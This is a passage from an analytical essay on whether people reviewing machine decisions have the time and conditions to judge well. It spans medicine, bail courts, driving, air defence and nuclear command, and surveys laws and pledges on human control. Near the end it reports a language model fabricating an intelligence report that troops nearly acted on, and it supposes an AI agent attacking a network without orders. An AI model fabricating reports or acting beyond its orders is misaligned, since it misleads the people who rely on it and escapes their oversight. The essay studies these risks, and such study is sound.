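The review offers little evidence about deferral, however. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person saw the machine's input and then made the final decision, whereas in a deferral system most cases never reach a person. Only three experiments divided the work between person and machine in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87.

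The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the review's 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. In a typical study, participants had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out whether they were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions that gave people the correct answers. Among studies that explained the machine's answers, human–machine combinations beat the better of the human or machine alone by about 0.30 when people got this feedback and fell short by 0.31 when they did not. The 0.30 figure is quite uncertain. No study varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the difference may have other causes.

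If feedback is what makes people useful, irreversible decisions are a bad place to rely on them, because they so seldom provide any.

### Judges who override a bail program

Bail courts provide better evidence, because the judges are professionals and the decisions are real. In a 2023 working paper, the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who received a program's recommendation and could override it. The New York study had only simulated a program's decisions. Both studies compared judges who got similar cases.

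When the judges overrode the program, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have. Most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent were more accurate and fairer than the program. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the program lacked, and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

Meehl would not have been surprised by the 90 per cent, but the other judges show that some people can recognise a broken-leg case. An average over all judges would have hidden them, and a policy based on that average would let either everyone or no one override the program. A court could instead send proposed overrides to judges with a good record. It would need to check that they also do well on later cases, since a few judges in any large group will have good records by luck.

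### Automation bias in medicine

A person who receives a case can err by overriding a good recommendation or by accepting a bad one. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested the second mistake in a randomised experiment with 457 American hospital clinicians. They described patients with acute respiratory failure and asked about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease as possible causes. Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. Compared with that rate, advice from a reasonably good program raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Advice from a program that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients, lowered it by 11.3 points.

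Some clinicians also saw which part of the X-ray had led to the program's answer, which should have shown them when the program was biased. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, not significantly less than the fall among clinicians who saw only the answer. The patients were descriptions on a screen, so the clinicians may have taken less care than they would on a ward, but they also had no other patients waiting.

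Experience helps people resist wrong advice, but not enough. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a program. All of them rated about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated only 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced 46 per cent.

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop in which military advisers, behavioural scientists and others went through a simulated nuclear crisis. Participants welcomed a machine's output when it supported what they already thought and dismissed it when it did not. A workshop is weak evidence, but if commanders behave the same way, a machine meant to correct them will influence them least when they are most wrong.

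### Taking back the wheel

Researchers have measured handover times most carefully in driving. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people ride in a simulated automated car at 70 miles an hour, then asked them to take over when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, enough time for the car to travel about 60 to 800 metres.

In a 2019 review of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took just under three seconds on average to take back control from an automated car. Driving well again takes longer. In a 2014 study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over. People react faster in emergencies, but they may not decide as well. In a 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and others, drivers given five seconds' warning reacted sooner than those given seven, but generally made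 worse decisions.

A fast response from a reviewer therefore shows little about whether he has understood the case. Driving is also easier than most deferred decisions, because the driver can see much of what he needs to know on the road ahead. Bainbridge mentions that operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once has very little information to go on.

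### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot battery

Two accidents show what can happen when a crew has minutes to decide and believes it is under attack.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. According to the navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

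The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the airliner climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and one had read a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport. The large screens did not show whether a target was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display. An officer warned that it might be a commercial flight. The aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings, some of which went out on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. Fogarty concluded that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major part.

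A Patriot missile crew made the opposite mistake on 23 March 2003, when they shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border and killed both airmen. Their computer had classified the returning jet as a missile aimed at the battery, and they believed it. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. They checked for a friendly identification signal and got none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. Their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

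The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot crews had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks. In that war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units faced nine missile attacks. If the software had mistaken 1 sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms, more than four for each real attack. The crew could have judged the alarm by how rare missiles were compared with aircraft, as Petrov judged his by what he knew about how wars start, but nobody had trained them to.

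The sailors would have done better to trust their machine more and the soldiers to trust theirs less, so neither trust nor distrust is safe as a general rule. Both crews would probably have benefited from more time, but they had reason to think that waiting could kill them. Arkin's argument that a machine can risk holding fire is strongest in cases like these. The cases are also evidence against relying on a human veto as the only safeguard, since people made the final decision in both.

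### Why deferred cases are hard

A good deferral system picks out hard cases, so a reviewer's usual accuracy is a poor guide to how well they will do on the cases they receive. Suppose a doctor errs in 5 per cent of all cases, but in 20 per cent of the hardest tenth and about 3 per cent of the rest. If a designer sets e, the reviewer's error rate, at 5 per cent, the system will send the doctor hard cases that the machine gets wrong only 10 per cent of the time, doubling the number of mistakes on those cases.

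People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In laboratory searches by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. Karla Evans and colleagues (2013) found that radiologists missed about 12 per cent of cancers in a test set where half the scans showed cancer, but about 30 per cent when the same scans were slipped into their ordinary work, where cancer is rare. A reviewer who receives mostly false alarms may likewise miss more of the real cases.

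Deferral can also make a condition more common among the cases a reviewer sees. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. Only about 3 per cent of the scans in the training data showed the condition they were looking for. When the methods passed a tenth of all scans to a reviewer, that tenth included between 38 and 48 per cent of the scans with the condition. The researchers then asked how such a lopsided set of cases affects the reviewer.

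In one experiment, 226 people recruited online each classified 150 photographs of galaxies as "smooth" or "non-smooth", a task that needs no expertise. One group saw equal numbers of both kinds and was right 75 per cent of the time. In the other two groups, 90 per cent of the photographs were of one kind, and people were right 65 and 66 per cent of the time.

People did worse on the common kind of galaxy, although Wolfe's findings suggest that they should have missed the rare kind. When 90 per cent of the galaxies were smooth, people recognised 62 per cent of the smooth ones and 86 per cent of the others. The balanced group recognised 72 per cent of the smooth ones. Pesenti and colleagues think that people expected a more even mix, so they grew suspicious after giving the same answer many times in a row and switched, as students do in a multiple-choice test when the answer keeps coming out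 as B. In the lopsided groups, switches after long runs were more often wrong, which fits this explanation.

The two results need not conflict. Someone looking for a weapon in a bag can stop searching too soon, whereas someone classifying a galaxy already has it in front of them. Professionals who know how often each kind of case comes up may also be less easily fooled than volunteers who get no feedback. But a judge who has just sent nine defendants to prison might well hesitate over the tenth for a reason unrelated to that defendant.

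Reviewers also get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7 per cent of healthy scans in the early morning but only 71.7 per cent in the late morning. That is a rise from about 173 to 283 false alarms per 1,000 healthy scans. Because e changes during the day, the deferral threshold should too.

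Mou and colleagues built a system that hands a person more cases when they are doing well and handles more itself when they tire. It learns how the person's accuracy usually changes over a session and tracks whether their recent answers were right. The researchers tested it partly with the recorded answers of three people who had labelled photographs. Compared with ordinary deferral, it raised overall accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance.

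Most of the gain came from knowing the usual daily pattern of tiredness. In the simulated tests, withholding all feedback on recent answers reduced accuracy by at most about a third of a point. This is encouraging for decisions whose outcomes nobody learns for years, because a hospital could use a known daily pattern without waiting for those outcomes. But the X-ray experts in the study were simulated, and the researchers exaggerated their tiredness to make the methods easier to compare. A system that decides more cases itself when people are tired also removes human checks at those times, including checks on its own mistakes. If the decision can safely wait until morning, a rested reviewer is often a better choice than a tired one or the machine.

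### What might help reviewers

The simplest remedy is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's answer. Pesenti and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment by Elizabeth Bondi and others, in which seeing the model's prediction pulled people's judgments towards it. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this remedy with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional reading before seeing the program's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with the program. Judging first thus makes people more independent, which helps only if they are good at the task. It is probably worth doing for cases the machine defers, because deferral is a sign that the machine's answer may be poor.

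Some evidence supports a minimum review time. In an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) with 199 people, some had to decide first, some had to ask for the machine's suggestion, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. People disliked these requirements, but taken together they reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that people given more time were less attached to a program's answer. Neither experiment involved professionals with a queue of cases. A minimum time, like any waiting period, also doesn't ensure that people use it to deliberate.

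Minimum times are of little use without a limit on workload. If a judge has five hours and each file needs at least 20 minutes, she can review at most 15 files. If the machine sends 40, the court needs more judges or a rule for the other 25. The safest rule is usually to take the reversible option until someone has read the file. American law limits the technicians who screen cervical smears to 100 slides a day, so such limits are practical. The evidence for any particular number is indirect and comes mostly from studies of tiredness like the one Mou and colleagues cite.

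Employers can also plant test cases. Airports add false images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, which shows who is paying attention and makes weapons seem less rare. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that people missed fewer targets after short bursts of searching with many targets and full feedback. Bainbridge warns against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they will stop trusting it. Old cases with known outcomes avoid that problem if reviewers know that some of their files are tests. Old cases may also be the only way to give reviewers feedback on irreversible decisions. For life support, these cases would have to involve patients whose treatment continued, who may differ from those whose treatment ended.

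Bainbridge recommends regular practice for skills that fade, either by letting operators control the process themselves for a short part of each shift or by using a simulator. Unforeseen faults cannot be simulated, so she would teach operators general strategies rather than fixed responses. She adds that operators of the most successful automatic systems may need the most training, because they so seldom have to act.

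Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse. Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop reported that hierarchies can silence dissent and that groups often followed the most confident speakers rather than the data. No good experiment seems to have tested whether protecting reviewers who refuse improves decisions. The bail results suggest caution, since most judges made poor use of their freedom to override the program.

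A sensible compromise is to let every reviewer stop an irreversible act, but let only reviewers with a proven record order one against the machine's advice. In the off-switch game, an overseer who often refused good acts was still useful as long as she never allowed a harmful one. The compromise fails when stopping is itself irreversible, as it may be for an officer facing a real attack.

### A trial of protected time

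None of these experiments compares a machine deciding alone with a machine that defers to people who have enough time. Breast screening would be a good place to make that comparison, because doctors eventually find out which women had cancer.

A program would read every scan, record its best answer, and pass on the tenth of scans for which its answer was least certain. The researchers would assign these scans at random to two groups of radiologists. One group would read them in the usual queue, with the program's answer on the screen. The other would have protected time, a short list, a minimum time for each scan, and access to earlier scans, and would see the program's answer only after writing down their own. Another radiologist would check every scan before the woman received her result, so nobody's treatment would depend on the program alone. Two years later, the researchers would compare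 each group's decisions with the program's recorded answers for the same scans.

If ordinary review led to mistakes on 10 per cent of the deferred scans and protected review on 7 per cent, the trial would need about 1,350 scans in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need more, because each radiologist reads many scans. Comparing missed cancers would take far more still, because they are much rarer than false alarms. The trial should count missed cancers and false alarms separately, since a missed cancer may be impossible to correct.

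If radiologists with protected time made fewer serious mistakes than the program, and radiologists working through the queue made more, the problem would be hurry, and hospitals could fix it by protecting time for these scans. If the program made fewer than either group, it should decide these scans itself, unless a reviewer could order a further test. The result would apply best to decisions where the reviewer has a file and a few days to study it, such as ending life support. It would apply much less to missile warnings, because nobody can give the reviewer more time.

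## Do rules that reserve decisions for people leave them time to decide?

Hospitals can protect time for their radiologists, but the law seldom requires it. Laws that require a person to make or oversee a decision usually specify who that person should be and what they must be able to do, but hardly any specify how much time they should have.

### What three sets of rules require

The European Union's AI Act goes into the most detail. Article 14 requires developers to build "high-risk" systems, which include many used in courts, policing and medicine, so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers should also stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,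 training, authority and support.

Neither article mentions time. A lawyer could argue that oversight is not effective if a radiologist has twenty seconds for each scan, and this seems the better reading. But a hospital could claim to have complied because its staff are trained and its stop button works. A court is unlikely to settle the matter soon, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as justice and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products such as medical devices.

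Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The right applies only to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The article doesn't require the human reviewer to be competent, but European regulators added in their guidance that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough. Neither the article nor the guidance sets a minimum time for the review.

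The American rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment in advance, by deciding where and when to use a weapon that then picks its own targets. A person therefore doesn't have to approve each attack, though many people think the directive requires it. The directive mentions time only to limit the weapon, which must finish an attack within the period the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions.

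| Rule | A person? | A competent person? | Enough time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes | Not mentioned |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, with exceptions | Only in regulators' guidance | Not mentioned |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, but not for each target | Yes, through training | Not mentioned |

The directive also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons, but it exempts supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The exemption makes sense because a crew that stops to discuss an incoming missile may not survive, but it means the directive requires less scrutiny where people have the least time to decide. The Patriot battery that shot down a British jet in 2003 was a similar defensive system.

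Regulators could fill the gap by limiting how many cases an employer may send to one reviewer in a day, as American law does for cervical smears. They would not have to guess how long each case needs.

### From warning to order in half an hour

A missile's flight time, which no employer controls, limits how long people have to decide after a warning. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take 10 to 15. Under launch on warning, a country fires its missiles after its sensors indicate an attack but before the first warhead lands. The usual reason is to launch missiles in fixed silos before the enemy can destroy them.

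The American procedures are secret, but Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who later studied nuclear command at Princeton, described them in several publications. President Ronald Reagan put his own share of the time at six minutes in his memoirs. Their accounts give roughly this sequence:

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the heat of the rockets | 1 minute |
| Warning officers judge whether the report is real | 3 minutes |
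| Staff reach the president, and a commander briefs him | A few minutes, with a briefing as short as 30 seconds |
| The president decides | 6 minutes |
| The president proves his identity by code, the Pentagon sends the order, and crews check it and launch | 5 minutes |

Radar confirmation, delays in reaching the president and the time needed to get the missiles clear of their silos take up the rest of the half hour. Other public estimates of how long the president would have to decide differ by several minutes. If the attack came from a submarine, he might have no time at all.

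The president does not have to launch on warning. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States could do so but did not rely on it, because enough of its forces would survive a first attack. Most decisions about nuclear weapons would also be slower. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that leaders might have days or weeks in other cases. A president considering using nuclear weapons first, as in the survey about a war with Iran, would set his own timetable.

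### What governments have promised

Governments have made several promises about human control of nuclear weapons, but none guarantees that people will have time to decide. The best known came from Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House statement, in which both men agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary made the same point. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposes extending the agreement to every country with nuclear weapons.

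The American commitment of 2022 was broader. The Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, so it covered warnings to the president as well as the president's orders. Congress was more cautious in its defence act for 2025, which made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two further bills in June 2026 to protect human judgment and accountability in the armed forces. Congress had not passed either by late November.

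In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. It asked the states concerned to keep these systems under human control and to say so publicly. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, 115 states voted for it, 8 voted against and 44 abstained. The United States and Russia voted against it, so it reflects the views of most governments more than those of the largest nuclear powers.

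On 19 November 2026, during the meetings around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Xi, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump issued a joint declaration. In the full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text does not mention AI or human control.

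The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This would go beyond nuclear weapons, but it is one official's account, and Frudd reports that the White House did not answer a request for more detail. According to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*, no official talks on AI in nuclear decisions followed the 2024 statement. Clubic adds that keeping a human in control also requires time to check what the AI reports.

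A president who approves a launch after looking at a screen for ninety seconds has kept all of these promises. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), an article in the November issue of *Arms Control Today*, argues that countries need cooperative agreements to turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards. This is surely right, but a safeguard that guaranteed time to decide would be hard to write, because the enemy largely determines how much time there is after a missile warning. A government can instead promise not to depend on a fast answer.

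### How AI could give leaders more time

The time left for the president is what remains after everyone else has used theirs:

time to decide = warning time − time to verify − time to brief − time to launch

Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are 30, 8, 4 and 8 minutes, which leaves the president 10 minutes to decide. If AI halves the time needed to verify the warning, he has 14. If the enemy also finds a way to delay detection by 10 minutes, the president has 4.

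Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes how AI might speed up verification. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or detect unusual sensor behaviour. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks.

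Filtering could help even if it saved no time during a real attack, because officers would have to assess fewer false alarms. A Senate inquiry in 1980 counted 147 alarms in eighteen months that were serious enough that officers had to assess whether they were attacks. But designers can't know how well a filter would recognise a real attack, because there is no nuclear attack on record. Agahi also points out that a program may detect a launch correctly without understanding the political situation, which was much of what Petrov relied on.

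People might also use the saved minutes for something other than deliberation. Staff could wait for one more sensor before calling the president, or planners could decide that he needs less time because the report is now so reliable. Someone has to reserve the saved minutes for the president's decision if they are meant to give him more time.

### How AI could take time away

AI could shorten the time available for a decision by helping an attacker move faster. On 23 November 2026 the *New York Times* reported on more than a hundred recent Chinese studies of military AI. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could help the United States cut its nuclear decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chinese researchers also fear that AI would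 help American forces find, track and strike China's missiles before China could use them.

The ninety seconds in this hypothetical scenario are the time American leaders might take to decide, not the warning Chinese leaders would have. The figure also looks implausible as a forecast. Software can speed up the checks and the paperwork, but it can't make a president think faster, so a ninety-second process would have to leave out most of his thinking. The United States would gain little from such speed in a first strike, since it would choose when to begin. China has more reason to worry that the United States could find a mobile launcher and hit it before it moves again, though La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) notes that the investigation does not show that AI can already locate China's missiles.

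Washington's actual plans are hard to judge from outside. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear operations are for now a lower priority at the Pentagon than other uses of AI. But *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a speech by the association's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI was now integral to his command's data analysis. Both can be true if the command uses AI for analysis and keeps it out of launch procedures. Beijing can't easily check this, and may prepare for the worst even if its fear is unjustified. If China expected to lose its missiles in a first strike, it would have more reason to launch on warning itself, and American leaders would then have to worry about Chinese false alarms.

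AI can also use up time by producing more information for people to review. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that today's systems could contribute to a nuclear war without launching or recommending anything. Warnings, images and reports can now arrive faster than people can take them in. Even accurate information may mislead people. In their example, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes the movement as a sign of preparation.

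Slovic and Lin cite as evidence the survey in which twenty times as many deaths barely changed support for a nuclear strike. The survey shows that people can weigh accurate numbers badly. It doesn't show that faster or more plentiful information makes this worse, because the researchers varied the casualties and the options but not the flow of reports. Research on time pressure supports that part of their argument better, because hurried people looked at less of the evidence and relied more on what they already believed.

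AI advice sometimes slows people down instead. In a 2024 war game about Taiwan, players took longer to decide because they stopped to examine the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. This delay is probably good in a crisis that lasts for days, but with six minutes left, the president might hear less from his advisers because of it.

### Two false reports that people caught

A false alarm in 1979 shows why people need time to check a warning. On 9 November, someone mistakenly sent a recorded missile-attack exercise outside the headquarters of the North American air-defence command, and American fighter aircraft took off without nuclear weapons. *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (Eurasia Review, 2026) reports that built-in checks exposed the mistake in less than six minutes. That is fast enough if the whole process takes half an hour, but if it took ninety seconds,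 the order could have been given several minutes before anyone discovered the mistake.

In the second case, American forces received intelligence in the spring of 2026 that a Chinese ship in Middle Eastern waters was secretly carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Aircraft with armed troops were already on their way to board the ship when officials who were still checking the report found that a language model had fabricated it. They found this out only minutes before the operation was due to begin, according to Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, which draws on CNN's reporting.

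People made the final decision and checked first, which could be counted as a success for human control. But they had time to check because the ship was moving slowly and nothing terrible would have happened if the aircraft had turned back or waited. They would have had no time to check a false report of incoming missiles. They also caught the mistake only after others had believed the report and acted on it. A promise to keep humans in charge of the last step would not have stopped the false report from reaching them.

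### Ending launch on warning

The most direct way to give leaders more time to decide is to stop planning to launch before enemy warheads land. In 2015 a commission led by James Cartwright, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, called for the United States and Russia to do this and to take their missiles off high alert. A president who plans to wait can ask for a second radar reading, call Moscow, or see whether any warheads explode. In terms of the theory of waiting, he keeps the option to retaliate and learns almost for certain whether the attack is real.

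Defenders of launch on warning object that waiting invites attack. If Russia knew that the United States would hold back, it could plan to destroy about 400 American missiles in their silos, and perhaps the president and his communications too. Submarines weaken this objection for the United States. Several American submarines are usually at sea, where an enemy would struggle to find them, and each can carry dozens of warheads, so an attacker who destroyed every silo would still face a devastating reply. Russia also could not be sure that a president would actually wait while missiles were in the air, so some of the deterrent effect of a fast launch would remain.

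The same doubt also limits the effect on Russia, which has less reason to follow if it can't verify that America has given up launching on warning. Physical steps, such as storing warheads apart from missiles, are easier to verify, but in a crisis both countries might rush to put them back, and whichever finished first would have an advantage. Diplomatic conditions are also poor. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian deployed strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*).

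The objection is stronger for China. It has about 620 warheads, and much of its recent expansion is around 320 silos in known positions. If AI also made its mobile launchers easier to find, waiting would put a larger share of its forces at risk. The United States could therefore give up launch on warning more safely than China could. It would also make it easier for China to wait by limiting its own ability to strike first.

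### Requiring a second person's consent

An American president can order a nuclear attack alone. Officers must confirm that the order is authentic, and two must act together to launch a missile, but none has to agree that the attack is wise. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote identification system, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it, although governments can waive this for police and border work.

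In 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a limited check on the first use of nuclear weapons. The defence secretary would first have to certify that the order was valid, and the attorney general that it was legal. Other proposals would require a declaration of war by Congress.

The deterrence objection is that an enemy might expect the second person to refuse, or might kill that person first. Suppose each of two officials has an 80 per cent chance of supporting retaliation after a real attack. If they decide independently, both support it 64 per cent of the time. In the earlier example, a challenger stays away if the chance of retaliation is above about 9 per cent, so requiring a second consent would weaken deterrence very little. A better objection is that one of the officials might be unreachable within six minutes. Betts and Waxman's version largely avoids this problem, because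 it applies when no missiles are on the way and the president can wait for a telephone call.

The benefit of requiring two people to agree depends on how independent their judgments are. If each would wrongly believe 10 per cent of false alarms, and their errors were independent, both would believe only 1 per cent. But if both look at the same faulty display, the figure could be close to 10 per cent. The second official should therefore see the underlying reports before hearing what the president or the program has concluded. A defence secretary whom the president can dismiss is also not fully independent. Even so, having to persuade someone else gives a president time to cool off, which matters if anger makes people underestimate the risk of striking back.

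### Crisis hotlines

Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in 1963, after the missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. On a call, one government can tell the other that a launch was a test or an accident, which the other could not learn by thinking for longer. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports a proposal for a line between the United States and China for incidents that involve autonomous AI. The line would be useful if an AI agent in one country attacked a network in the other without orders from anyone.

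A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Warnings also have to reach the people who will act on them. Before launching a research rocket in 1995, Norway notified Russia, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crew, who reported a possible attack.

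One objection to a hotline is that an attacker could delay the response by falsely claiming that a real launch was an accident. Another is that an adversary who expects to talk its way out of a crisis may take more risks at the start. Some Chinese officials have compared such arrangements to seat belts that encourage people to drive faster. The first objection matters only if a few minutes' delay would prevent retaliation, which is another reason to rely on weapons that can survive an attack. A country that does not need to launch on warning has time to call and check whether the answer is true. Hotlines may encourage risk-taking, but that argument would justify removing almost any safeguard, and the Cuban crisis became dangerous even though there was no hotline.
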